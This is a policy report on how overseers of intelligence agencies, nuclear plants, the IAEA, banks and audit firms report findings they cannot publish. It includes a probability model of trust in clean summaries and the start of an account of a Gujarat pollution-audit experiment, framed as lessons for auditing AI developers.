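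Still, the obligation is limited. The Commissioner need not give reasons for declining or reply by any deadline, and the provision does not entitle the committee to see the results of an investigation that goes ahead. The Commissioner's full reports go to the Prime Minister. In the American system, by contrast, an inspector general who cannot obtain significant documents must tell the committees directly. The British Prime Minister also has more power than the committee to set the Commissioner's agenda, because the 2016 Act lets the Prime Minister direct the Commissioner to keep an aspect of the agencies' work under review.

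### Editing a British report

The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) describes how the committee's reports reach the public. The agencies first check the facts and figures. They can then ask the committee to remove passages that would expose targets, methods, sources or operational capabilities, but they must show how publication would do damage. If the committee rejects a request and the agency still expects serious damage to national security, the head of the agency must argue the case in person. This rule is sensible because agency heads are unlikely to do so for a deletion that only spares them embarrassment.

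The report then goes to the Prime Minister. The committee must exclude anything that the Prime Minister, after consulting it, considers "prejudicial to the continued discharge of the functions" of the agencies or of other bodies that the committee oversees. It can still put the excluded material in a separate report to the Prime Minister.

The 2013 Act also requires every report to Parliament to state whether the committee has excluded anything on these grounds. Similarly, the Prime Minister may leave out parts of the Commissioner's annual report, but must tell Parliament whether they have done so.

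The committee puts three asterisks wherever it has removed text, rather than stating only that something is missing. The published report is otherwise identical to the classified one. Readers can therefore see which arguments are incomplete and treat the conclusions with caution, but they cannot tell from the asterisks whether a name or a page was removed, or why. Some of the deletions cover the committee's own recommendations. The committee published its report on international partnerships in December 2023 and received a private update on the redacted recommendations a year later, so the government still had to account for advice that the public could not read.

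The Act sets no deadline for the Prime Minister to clear a report. The committee sent its report on Russian interference to Johnson in October 2019, and he had not cleared it when Parliament dissolved for an election the following month. The report came out only in July 2020, once there was a new committee to publish it. The report on international partnerships came out more than two years after the committee finished taking evidence, a delay the committee blames on the government. Even an accurate report loses much of its value to a legislature if it arrives after the relevant election or after the policy has changed.

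### The detainee inquiry

The committee's hardest dispute over access concerned witnesses. It spent several years examining how British intelligence officers had dealt with detainees held by the United States and other partners after the attacks of September 2001. The documents showed 232 cases in which British personnel continued to supply questions or intelligence to foreign services after they knew of or suspected mistreatment. In another 198 cases, they received intelligence from detainees who they knew, or should have suspected, were being mistreated.

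The committee wanted to ask the officers involved what they had known and what their superiors had told them. Theresa May's government restricted which officers the committee could question and what it could ask. The committee concluded that it could not produce a credible account under those restrictions, so in June 2018 it ended the inquiry early and published what it had.

The 2013 Act already protects witnesses. Nobody may use their evidence against them in civil, disciplinary or criminal proceedings unless they gave it in bad faith. This weakens the case for shielding junior staff from questions about their superiors' decisions, though a government may have good reason to do so. The Act also lets the committee hear evidence on oath, but not compel anyone to attend. The committee could therefore read about what officers had done and still be unable to ask them why, which is a serious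 gap in an inquiry that depends on what people knew.

The Commissioner became involved after the inquiry had ended, when May asked Adrian Fulford, who then held the office, to propose improvements to the official guidance for officers who deal with detainees in foreign custody, taking account of the committee's views. The government adopted his new version in 2019. The committee's findings therefore led to work by the inspector, but the request came from the Prime Minister, whose government had just limited the inquiry.

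### Who controls the committee's office

The Intelligence and Security Committee's recent complaints are about its own staff and budget. Its small office belongs to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister. The Cabinet Office also contains two of the bodies the committee oversees, the Joint Intelligence Organisation and the National Security Secretariat. In a July 2025 press notice, the committee repeated its view that an overseer should not "sit within, and be beholden to, an organisation which it oversees".

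The annual report adds that acute problems with resources and governance, and gaps in the Intelligence and Security Committee's remit, at times left the committee "unable to perform its statutory functions". By the time the committee published the report in December 2025, the government had begun to address this, and the committee announced that it had secured a short-term increase in staff and was recruiting. The dispute continued, however. Lewis (2026), in *Cabinet Office*, a Commons question to ministers, quoted the report's complaint of "continued interference by the Cabinet Office" and said that, as a former chairman, he could vouch for the concern.

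The 2013 Act probably does not prevent a remedy. It allows a minister to supply staff and accommodation to the committee directly, which is how the Cabinet Office gained such control, but it also allows a minister to pay either House of Parliament for expenses it incurs on the committee's behalf. The government could therefore fund an office that Parliament runs.

The gaps in the remit have a similar cause. The 2013 Act names the three main agencies, but a memorandum of understanding between the committee and the Prime Minister lists everything else the committee may oversee. The memorandum can change only if the Prime Minister agrees, and intelligence work has since spread to policy departments it does not cover. During the passage of the Act, the government told Parliament that the committee should oversee "substantively all" of central government's intelligence and security activities.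 The committee has complained in successive annual reports that it no longer does.

Elections also interrupt the committee's work, because members lose their seats on it when Parliament dissolves. After the dissolution of 30 May 2024, there was no committee until 16 December, more than five months after the general election, and no annual report was published that year. The Commissioner stays in post through an election, so inspections can continue, but there is no committee to refer matters to the Commissioner or question ministers about what the inspections find.

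### Canada's unequal pair

NSIRA began work in July 2019. Before then, Canada had separate review bodies for particular agencies, and none could easily follow an operation from one agency into another. While the bill to create NSIRA was before Parliament, the Library of Parliament described the planned agency as a single expert body that would examine whether all the federal government's national security and intelligence activities were lawful, reasonable and necessary. NSIRA can see anything departments hold, including legally privileged advice, except cabinet confidences such as records of ministers' discussions.

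NSICOP, which dates from 2017, consists of members of both Houses but is not legally a committee of Parliament. The Prime Minister recommends its members, chooses its chair and receives its reports. Its access is narrower than NSIRA's. In addition to cabinet confidences, the law denies it material such as the identities of secret sources and information directly related to a police investigation that may lead to a prosecution. A minister can block a review of an ongoing operation if the review would harm national security, and can refuse certain operational information on similar grounds.

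NSICOP cannot get round these limits by asking NSIRA. Under Justice Canada's *National Security and Intelligence Review Agency Act* (2019), NSIRA must not give NSICOP information that falls within the exclusions in NSICOP's own statute. It must also withhold information that a minister has refused to give NSICOP, if the minister has notified NSIRA of the refusal. This is logical, because ministers' refusals would have little effect if NSIRA could disclose the information anyway. But it means that NSIRA can know why an NSICOP conclusion is wrong and be unable to explain this to the committee.

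A useful side effect of the notification is that NSIRA learns when a minister has refused something to the legislators. NSIRA can usually read the material itself, then consider whether the refusal was hiding a problem and whether to start its own review. A minister who wants to conceal misconduct therefore takes a risk by refusing.

The law requires both bodies to cooperate to avoid unnecessary duplication. An MP explaining the relevant clause to a parliamentary committee said it also gave them explicit authority to exchange a range of classified information related to their reviews, according to the debate record on openparliament.ca. To carry out the duty to cooperate, their secretariats have agreed a memorandum of understanding, published by NSIRA, on how they share information and safeguard what they receive.

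Cooperation worked reasonably well in 2023, when both bodies reviewed foreign interference in Canadian politics. NSIRA studied how intelligence about Chinese interference had moved through the government, while NSICOP looked more broadly at the threat and the government's response. But the duty to avoid duplication does not give NSICOP a right to request an NSIRA review and receive an answer, though a minister can refer a matter to NSIRA.

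NSICOP has also lost some trust because it sits outside Parliament. In 2021 the House of Commons ordered the government to produce unredacted documents about the dismissal of two scientists from a high-security laboratory in Winnipeg. The government sent them to NSICOP instead, arguing that its members had the necessary clearances. Opposition parties refused to accept that this complied with the order, because NSICOP answers to the Prime Minister, and the Conservatives withdrew their members from it. The government's concern about security was reasonable, and NSICOP was well equipped to handle the papers. But much of Parliament did not regard NSICOP as Parliament's own body, so it could not examine them on Parliament's behalf.

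### Canada's rule on revised reports

NSICOP sends its reports to the Prime Minister, who can direct the committee to produce a revised version without material that would harm national security, defence or international relations, or that is legally privileged. The revised version must be clearly labelled as revised and include the extent of the revisions and the reasons for them. The Prime Minister then has 30 sitting days to lay the report before Parliament.

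This rule is stronger than the British one, which requires only a statement that something is missing. NSICOP's practice is also more helpful to readers. It marks simple deletions with asterisks, and where a deletion would make a passage unintelligible, it puts a short summary of the missing text between asterisks. NSICOP must also report each year how often ministers blocked a review or refused it information, so Parliament can tell whether a lack of findings might be due to restricted access.

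However, labelling revisions does not prove that the original was right. In June 2024 NSICOP reported that some members of Parliament had knowingly or half-knowingly helped foreign states to interfere in Canadian politics. The published version did not name them. Party leaders with security clearance read the full report and disagreed about how serious its findings were. In January 2025 Marie-Josée Hogue, the judge who led a public inquiry into foreign interference, said she had seen no evidence of traitors in Parliament and that some of NSICOP's findings were inaccurate or too definite.

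Readers of the revised report knew that it left out names and evidence, but they could not have known that some of the allegations were too strong. Another body had to examine the underlying intelligence to discover that. The CIA inspector general's 2004 review was a similar case, except that NSICOP overstated a problem.

### Australia's committee and the ban on operations

Of the three countries, Australia separates its two bodies most sharply. The Inspector-General examines whether the intelligence agencies act legally and properly and respect human rights. The office can enter premises, demand documents and question witnesses under oath, so it can examine an operation in great detail. In 2012, for instance, it published an inquiry into Mamdouh Habib, an Australian who had been held in Egypt and at Guantánamo Bay. It found no evidence that Australian officials had taken part in his transfer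 to Egypt, but criticised how little the agencies had done to find out about his welfare.

The PJCIS could not have conducted that inquiry, because the law bars it from reviewing particular operations, whether past, current or planned. British legislators can study a finished operation if the Prime Minister agrees it is important enough. The PJCIS also may not review intelligence sources and methods or intelligence-gathering priorities. It does review the agencies' administration and spending, and it plays a large part in scrutinising national security bills.

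Supporters of the ban argue that operational oversight needs time and specialist knowledge that members of parliament lack, and that politicians might use operational secrets against each other. The Inspector-General has the time and knowledge, and does not stand for election. But the PJCIS also advises Parliament on whether the agencies need new powers, which is hard to judge without knowing how they have used their existing ones. For that information, the committee depends heavily on what the Inspector-General and the agencies choose to tell it.

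A 2017 independent review of Australian intelligence recommended that the PJCIS be able to ask the Inspector-General to inquire into the legality and propriety of a particular operation and to report back to the committee as well as to ministers. Committee members would still not investigate operations themselves.

### What Australia changed in 2025

Australia passed the Strengthening Oversight of the National Intelligence Community Act in late 2025. Like most earlier changes to the country's oversight system, it followed a series of independent reviews. The Federal Register of Legislation lists it as Act No. 75 of 2025, in force, with a registered text dated 4 December 2025. An Australian act can be in force before all its amendments have started, so some of the changes below may not apply yet.

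The largest change is that the Inspector-General and the PJCIS will both oversee more agencies. The Parliament of Australia's *Strengthening Oversight of the National Intelligence Community Bill 2025* (2025) adds the criminal intelligence commission, the financial intelligence agency AUSTRAC, the federal police and the Department of Home Affairs to the jurisdiction of both. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland announced that oversight would now cover all ten agencies in the national intelligence community (Rowland, in *Albanese Government delivers legislation to strengthen oversight of the National Intelligence Community*). Because both bodies will oversee the same agencies, they can discuss a problem that involves several of them without either having to leave out an agency that only the other may examine.

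The committee can now also review proposed or expiring counter-terrorism and national security laws on its own initiative, so a government that wants to rush a bill through can no longer prevent a review by not requesting one.

The act is also meant to bring the PJCIS closer to the Inspector-General and to the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor, who reviews how security laws work in practice. In *Tabling Statement*, which presented the committee's report on the bill to the Senate, Ciccone welcomed provisions for the three to share information and, "where appropriate", for briefings to the committee. In a briefing, members can ask what the Inspector-General has been finding and suggest where to look next. His description leaves open who decides when a briefing is appropriate, and whether it will be candid or repeat the published annual report.

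Because the Department of Home Affairs does many things besides intelligence, a government regulation will define which of its functions come under oversight in the new arrangement. In its *Advisory report on the Strengthening Oversight of the National Intelligence Community Bill* (2025), the PJCIS asked that the regulation define those functions clearly and that the government amend it promptly whenever the department's administration changes. The request was sensible, given how far the British memorandum has fallen behind the movement of intelligence work between departments. A government that defines what its overseers may look at can shrink their jurisdiction without changing the law, by reorganising a department and leaving the definition as it was.

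### Information going up and requests coming down

All three countries have better arrangements for informing legislators than for letting them direct an inspector's attention. In each country, inspectors' public reports go to parliament. Canada's two bodies can also exchange classified information, within NSICOP's limits, and Australia's 2025 act provides for information sharing and briefings. Legislators also learn what their committee did not see or could not publish through the Canadian count of ministers' refusals and the British statement of exclusions.

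Britain's referral power is the clearest case of a request that an inspector must answer. The power is modest, but the Commissioner cannot simply ignore the committee, and members could ask about a refusal. Canada's duty to cooperate lets NSICOP suggest a subject to NSIRA, with no assurance of a reply. Australia's new briefings at least give members a chance to ask for an inquiry, but they would be worth much more if the inspector had to answer such requests, as intended in the 2017 review.

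Heads of government and the ministers responsible for the agencies have more influence over the inspectors than legislators do. The British Prime Minister can direct the Commissioner to keep a subject under review, a Canadian minister can refer a matter to NSIRA, and an Australian Prime Minister can request an inquiry, as Julia Gillard did in Habib's case. These powers have led to useful work. But a government is least likely to use them when an inquiry would embarrass it, so a committee would most need its own referral power in those cases.

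## How do inspectors of nuclear plants, banks and audit firms report what they cannot publish?

Inspectors of nuclear plants, banks and audit firms are in some ways a closer precedent for auditors of AI developers than overseers of intelligence agencies are. Intelligence agencies belong to the governments that oversee them, while AI developers are private companies with trade secrets, shareholders and customers. International nuclear inspectors are also relevant because they examine sovereign states, which can refuse them entry. Inspectors in all four systems learn much more than they publish.

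| | US nuclear plants | International nuclear safeguards | US banks | US audit firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | International Atomic Energy Agency | Federal Reserve and other bank regulators | Public Company Accounting Oversight Board |
| What stays secret | Details of security findings | Most information about individual states | Examination findings and ratings | Criticisms of quality control that the firm fixes within 12 months |
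| Who receives a fuller account | The operator and congressional committees | The inspected state and, where necessary, the agency's Board of Governors | The bank | The firm, the Securities and Exchange Commission and state regulators |
| What the public receives | Most inspection reports, and combined security results | Conclusions and summarised data | Industry-wide figures and formal enforcement orders | Findings on individual audits, and quality-control criticisms left unfixed |
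| A revealing failure | Davis-Besse, 2002 | Iraq, 1991 | Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | The KPMG leaks, 2015–2017 |

### An inspector with an office at the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed its own inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. Each plant has at least two resident inspectors. According to the NRC, they visit control rooms, read operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and ask employees whether they have safety concerns. They also receive allegations from staff, so an employee can speak to a federal official without leaving the site.

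Section 50.70 of the NRC's regulations requires plant operators to give resident inspectors "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". OpenAI has pledged similar employee-level access to outside evaluators. Inspectors must still identify themselves and follow the plant's rules on security, radiation and personal safety. The operator must provide a rent-free office where nobody can see or overhear the inspector's work. Employees may not warn their colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

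According to an NRC rulemaking paper, the comparison with employees came from people who commented on a draft of the rule. It makes violations fairly easy to recognise. If a guard stops an inspector at a door while employees walk through it, the operator has probably broken the rule. Disputes still arose, and in October 1979 Wisconsin Electric Power wrote about an inspector's challenge to the access procedures at its Point Beach plant. NRC guidance that discusses the letter requires immediate unescorted access except in areas where employees themselves need training or an escort, which it covers separately.

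An inspector who spends years at one plant may start to sympathise with the people who run it. The NRC therefore limits resident inspectors to seven years at a plant, discourages them from attending social events with plant employees, and requires them to disclose existing relationships with staff or contractors.

### What the NRC publishes and what it sends to Congress

Most of the nuclear inspectors' work becomes public. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Oversight of Nuclear Power Plants*, inspectors document every inspection and finding in reports that go to the utility and into a public database. The public can also see how serious the NRC considers the findings, which it grades green, white, yellow or red in order of increasing significance.

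Security is the main exception. In November 2004 the NRC's commissioners decided to withhold the details of security findings because an attacker could use them. The cover letters of security inspection reports remain on the NRC website. A public table shows whether a plant has a security finding worse than green, but not what the problem is.

Congress receives more than the public does. The law requires the NRC to report every year to one Senate and one House committee on its security inspections, in unclassified form and, if needed, in classified form. In June 2026 the NRC (2026) sent its report for 2025 to the chairs of both committees and of three subcommittees, with a copy to a senior Democrat on each. It enclosed a public document and a confidential annex with details of each finding, and asked the recipients to show the annex only to people who needed to know. The NRC had nothing classified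 to report that year, so committee staff without security clearances could presumably read the annex, unlike the CIA inspector general's 2004 review.

The public enclosure, the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, records 162 inspections and 64 findings, nearly all of very low significance. It also covers 33 mock attacks by a trained team. The guards' response was effective in 30 of them, marginal in one and ineffective in two.

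The watchdog group POGO (2008) complained that an earlier edition of the report did not say how many mock attacks the NRC had run or at which plants. It asked what a resident of Westchester County, New York, could learn from the report about the nearby Indian Point plant. The NRC now publishes the number of exercises but keeps the detailed results in the annex. This is reasonable until a plant fixes the weakness that an exercise exposed. The case for secrecy is weaker after that, but the policy sets no date for publishing the details.

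### What inspectors missed at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a large cavity into the steel head of the reactor vessel while resident inspectors were stationed at the plant. Only a thin inner lining still held back the high-pressure coolant.

The NRC's inspectors had good access. But *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that they had known of signs of leakage and corrosion without recognising their importance or fully communicating what they knew.

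The NRC's inspector general also criticised a later decision by NRC staff to let the operator put off an inspection of the reactor vessel by about six weeks. The inspector general concluded that staff allowed the delay largely because they worried about what a shutdown would cost the company. ENR, a construction industry magazine, reported that the NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, sharply criticised this conclusion. The NRC (2004) also objected that a draft of the GAO report was unbalanced. But its staff accepted a good deal of the criticism. *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* (Bell, 2004) cites an internal NRC memorandum that described the agency's work during a refuelling shutdown in April 2000 as an "institutional failure".

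The GAO and the inspector general could find these mistakes because they went back to the evidence, as others had to for the CIA and NSICOP reports.

### Fewer inspections and fewer findings

Security findings fell by 48 per cent between 2024 and 2025. The NRC attributes this largely to fewer problems in areas such as cybersecurity and access control, but also to a change in how it inspects. A lapse in government funding also reduced the number of inspections from 180 to 162. A legislator therefore cannot tell from this figure how much of the fall came from better security at the plants and how much from less inspection.

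This will become harder to judge, because in March 2026 the NRC's commissioners approved a leaner inspection programme. Together with changes made in 2025 and others proposed for security, it cuts routine inspection hours by 38 per cent, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The NRC will keep two resident inspectors at each plant, but will document fewer findings of very low significance. It had already reduced checking in 2025, when it began guiding inspectors to complete the minimum number of samples for each procedure rather than a higher "nominal" number, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026).

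The NRC says its revised security inspections use about half the resources of the earlier ones. By 2028 the plants will run the mock attacks themselves while the NRC observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). An operator that designs the test of its own guards has a reason to make it easy, so the observers will need to report how hard the exercise was as well as whether the guards stopped the attack.

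Before the vote, Nilsen (2026), in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*, collected views on the proposed cuts. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, argued that inspections of security, radiation protection and emergency planning turned up few problems because the plants now managed these areas well. An unnamed NRC employee replied, "We have found stuff the plants did not find." The employee called some of these findings significant but did not expect the cuts to cause another major accident. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, pointed to the Fukushima disaster in Japan, where regulators had let the plant's owner largely police itself.

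Groom's argument is partly fair, since it makes little sense to keep inspecting heavily where inspectors rarely find anything. But the new programme will tend to produce fewer recorded findings even if the plants get worse, so Congress would need to see the hours worked and samples taken alongside the number of findings.

### Inspecting a sovereign state

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that governments are not using civilian nuclear material to make weapons. Its inspectors measure the material, compare the results with the government's accounts, and install seals and cameras. The governments they inspect worry about revealing commercial secrets as well as military ones.

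The IAEA's standard agreement with states that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons is based on a document called INFCIRC/153. It forbids the agency to pass on what it learns, with two exceptions. The agency may give specific information to its Board of Governors and to staff who need it for their work, but only as far as the agency's duties require. It may also publish summarised information about the nuclear material it monitors, if the Board decides to do so and the states concerned agree.

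Under INFCIRC/153, a state can block publication of even a summary that concerns it. An older rule, which IAEA (2026) reprints, was slightly more open. It let the Board publish summarised lists of monitored items on its own authority and required the states' consent only for additional information.

The Board represents 35 governments, and some of them may be rivals of the state under inspection, which is a good reason not to give it every inspector's notes. It relies instead on the agency's annual conclusions about each state and on special reports when something is wrong. If the Board concludes that the agency cannot verify that a state's material remains in peaceful use, it can report the matter to the United Nations Security Council.

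A board that does not see the evidence can still ask how inspectors reach their conclusions. In 2013 the IAEA's director general reported to the Board on plans to tailor inspections to each state. Member states asked for more explanation, which the director general provided in the *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). Members could then discuss whether the method was sound and fair without seeing confidential information. But the document was marked for restricted distribution, so it was not meant for the public.

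The system's best-known failure came to light in 1991, after the Gulf War, when inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site they had visited regularly. Their earlier conclusions had covered only the material Iraq had declared. A reader who thought those conclusions covered Iraq's whole nuclear programme would have been badly misled, even if every measurement was correct.

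In 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol to deal with this problem. States that accept it must declare much more about their nuclear activities and give inspectors wider access. The IAEA says its main aim is to provide assurance about both declared and possible undeclared activities. A state has to agree to the protocol separately, so the agency's conclusions are still broader for some countries than for others.

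### Secret warnings at Silicon Valley Bank

Bank examiners have some of the deepest access of any inspectors. They can read loan files, board papers and internal risk reports, and at the largest banks they work all year round. They send their findings to the bank's managers and directors. American regulators treat these findings and the accompanying ratings as *confidential supervisory information*, which belongs to the regulator. A bank may not publish even favorable findings or ratings without permission.

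Formal enforcement orders are normally public, so secrecy matters most at the earlier stage, when a supervisor has told a bank to fix something and is waiting for it to do so. Congress can question the regulators, but the information it routinely receives about this stage is mostly industry-wide figures.

Bank examiners have good reasons to keep their doubts about a bank confidential. Depositors who read about those doubts might all withdraw their money, which could ruin a bank that would otherwise have recovered. Managers may also speak more frankly to an examiner who will not publish what they say.

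Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after its depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day. It had lost heavily on long-term bonds when interest rates rose, and most of its deposits were too large for government insurance to cover in full. The Federal Reserve, its main federal supervisor, published a review the following month. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*.

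Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led the review. In his covering letter in Federal Reserve (2023), he blames the bank's managers and directors first, but also says that supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action". They did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and when they found weaknesses, they did not do enough to make sure the bank fixed them. The Federal Reserve began work on an enforcement action in August 2022 and had not finished it when the bank collapsed, according to GAO findings reported in News Sniffer's *Key Takeaways From Regulatory Review of Bank Failures*.

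The reasons for the delay are more contentious. Barr wrote in his letter, quoted in bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, that a change in supervisory policy had lowered standards and made supervision less effective. The change took place under his predecessor, Randal Quarles, so Barr was partly blaming his own institution's failure on someone who had left. The Federal Reserve inspector general's separate *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended, among other things, guidance that would make supervisors consider future risks as well as current financial indicators. This suggests a failure of judgment in addition to any change in policy.

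According to CCUL, a trade association for credit unions, the Federal Reserve released more than two dozen confidential documents with its review, including supervisory letters, examination results and warnings. The public could not read what the examiners had told the bank until after it failed.

Examiners should not necessarily publish every warning, because publishing these might only have brought the bank run forward. But secrecy also protected the supervisors from questions about why so many findings were still open. A confidential list of overdue findings, sent to a few legislators, would have let them ask without alarming depositors. A leak would have been dangerous, so it would be safer to list only findings that had been open for a long time.

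### A secret that lasts 12 months

After the accounting scandal at Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the firms that audit public companies. The board works under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its inspectors review a sample of a firm's audits, along with the firm's quality controls, such as its procedures for training and supervising auditors.

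Section 104 of the Act (OpenJurist, *15 USC 7214*) requires the board to send its inspection report, with any letter of response from the firm, to the SEC and state regulators. The board also publishes the report, without confidential and proprietary information. It must withhold criticisms of the firm's quality controls for 12 months, and it publishes them only if the firm has not addressed them to the board's satisfaction by then.

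This gives a firm a strong reason to act, because clients may leave an auditor whose weaknesses are public. It also avoids the problem at Silicon Valley Bank, where a finding could stay open and secret indefinitely. If an audit firm does nothing for a year, the finding against it becomes public. The board does not have to win a disciplinary case first, though the firm can ask the SEC to review the board's judgment.

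William McDonough, an early chairman of the board, called the rule "a wonderful discipline". But CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reported that some campaigners for stronger audit committees (the company directors who deal with auditors) thought it unfair to the audit firms' clients. For up to a year, a company may rely on an auditor without knowing that inspectors have found serious weaknesses in how the firm works. It might then have to correct accounts that the firm approved. The SEC knows about the weaknesses during that year, but the company and its investors bear most of the risk.

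Little direct evidence shows that the rule improves audits. Outsiders learn about a firm's problems only if the firm fails to fix them in time, so they cannot check whether the board was too easily satisfied in the other cases. In October 2011 the board published quality-control criticisms of Deloitte, the first time it had done this to one of the four largest firms. The board was evidently willing to use the rule against a powerful firm, but the criticisms came from a 2007 inspection and were about four years old when published. Publication is slow partly because the 12 months begin only once the report is finished, and the board then needs time to judge the firm's response.

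The KPMG scandal is indirect evidence that firms care about inspections. Between 2015 and 2017, people at KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect, with help from current and former board employees. KPMG staff then went back over some of those audits before the inspectors arrived. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges. Pressure to do well can lead a firm to improve the audits it expects to be inspected instead of its work in general. Inspectors therefore have to keep their plans secret, just as nuclear plant employees are forbidden to announce an inspector's arrival.

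In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and moved its work to the SEC. The provision was removed in the Senate, but the SEC still appoints the board's members and approves its budget, and could weaken the inspections considerably without any change to the 12-month rule.

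## Which reporting rules make a summary trustworthy?

A committee that reads a clean summary still has to estimate how likely it is that something is seriously wrong. That depends on how often inspectors find failings and how often someone removes a finding before the committee can read it. A small model shows how the two combine and which reporting rules help with each problem.

### A model of a clean summary

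Let *p* be the chance, before an inspection, that an organisation has a serious failing. Let *d* be the chance that the inspector finds the failing if there is one, and *s* the chance that someone then keeps the finding out of the summary by deleting it, softening it or holding it back. A real failing therefore appears in the summary with chance *q* = *d*(1 − *s*). We assume that inspectors raise no false alarms.

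A summary is clean if there is no failing, which has a chance of 1 − *p*, or if there is a failing that the summary omits, which has a chance of *p*(1 − *q*). Together these come to 1 − *pq*. The chance of a failing after a clean summary is the chance of an omitted failing divided by this total:

*p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*)

If one organisation in ten has a serious failing, the results are:

| | *d* | *s* | *q* | Chance of a failing after a clean summary |
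|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good detection, no suppression | 80% | 0% | 80% | 2.2% |
| Good detection, half suppressed | 80% | 50% | 40% | 6.3% |
| Poor detection, no suppression | 40% | 0% | 40% | 6.3% |

If 100 of 1,000 organisations have a serious failing, an inspector who finds 80 of these and reports them all leaves 920 clean summaries, of which 20 are wrong. If someone suppresses half of the 80 findings, there are 960 clean summaries, of which 60 are wrong. The result is the same if the inspector finds only 40 failings and reports them all, so suppressing half the findings harms the reader as much as halving detection.

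Suppression and poor detection need different remedies, though. After suppression, someone already knows about 40 of the 60 hidden failings, and a better reporting rule could get those 40 disclosed. When detection is poor, nobody knows about any of the 60, so the committee could read the inspector's whole file without learning of them. Only wider access, more time or more skilled inspectors would help.

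How much readers can trust a clean summary also depends on how likely a serious failing was before the audit. If the chance was 50 per cent, it is still 16.7 per cent after a clean summary, even if the auditor is good at detecting failings and nobody suppresses the findings.

### What a marked redaction adds

So far, the reader cannot tell whether a finding has been withheld from a summary. Suppose a new rule requires a visible mark wherever someone removes text. Officials follow the rule but still withhold half of the inspector's findings. They also remove harmless secrets, such as names, from 30 per cent of the reports that have no withheld finding.

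Of the 960 clean summaries, 40 have a withheld finding and 920 do not. Of those 920, 276 (30 per cent) have harmless redactions and 644 have no marks. The 20 failings that the inspector missed are spread evenly across the 920, so 6 relate to redacted summaries and 14 to unmarked ones.

| Clean summaries | Number | With a hidden failing | Chance of a failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No redactions | 644 | 14 | 2.2% |
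| Redactions | 316 | 46 (40 withheld, 6 missed) | 14.6% |

A reader can now trust an unredacted summary as much as if nobody suppressed anything. There are still 60 hidden failings, but the committee knows where to ask questions. The redacted third of the summaries accounts for 46 of them.

Marking redactions helps readers only if officials redact sparingly. If only 5 per cent of the reports without failings had redactions, almost half of redacted summaries would conceal a failing. If all of them did, that share would return to 6.3 per cent and the marks would be useless to readers.

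### What the model leaves out

In the model, detection and suppression are fixed, but real organisations adapt to the rules. An organisation that has to mark its deletions can reword a finding until it sounds minor, or black out harmless passages in every report so that the important deletions do not stand out. It can also hide the evidence from the inspector, so that detection gets worse and there is less to suppress. But managers who expect an inspector to catch them may fix the failing, which would lower *p*.

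The model also includes only one kind of failing, but in practice officials have more reason to suppress a grave finding than a trivial one. A committee might be reassured to learn that 95 per cent of findings reach it, even though the missing 5 per cent are the ones it most needs to see.

Finally, the calculation assumes that readers know how much suppression to expect. Economists have argued since papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981 that sceptical readers can force disclosure. If readers assume the worst about anyone who stays silent, everyone with a result better than the worst has a reason to publish it. An article at VoxEU, an economics website, concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means.

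Real readers are less sceptical than this theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports laboratory games in which senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. A committee rarely gets such feedback, since it may take years to learn that a clean summary was wrong. In the example above, a committee that assumed no suppression would put the chance of a failing at 2.2 per cent when it was 6.3 per cent.

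### The Gujarat experiment

It is usually impossible to measure how much an auditor misses or suppresses, because nobody else checks the same facts at the same time. An experiment in Gujarat, India, is a rare exception.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measure their pollution in three seasons of the year and report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules required auditors to be recertified every two years, barred them from auditing a plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed them to be decertified for inaccurate reports. But the plants chose and paid the auditors. Plants typically paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

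Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the Board to test an alternative over two years. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They left 240 plants under the old system and moved 233, chosen at random, to a new one with four parts:

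- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees an audit for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

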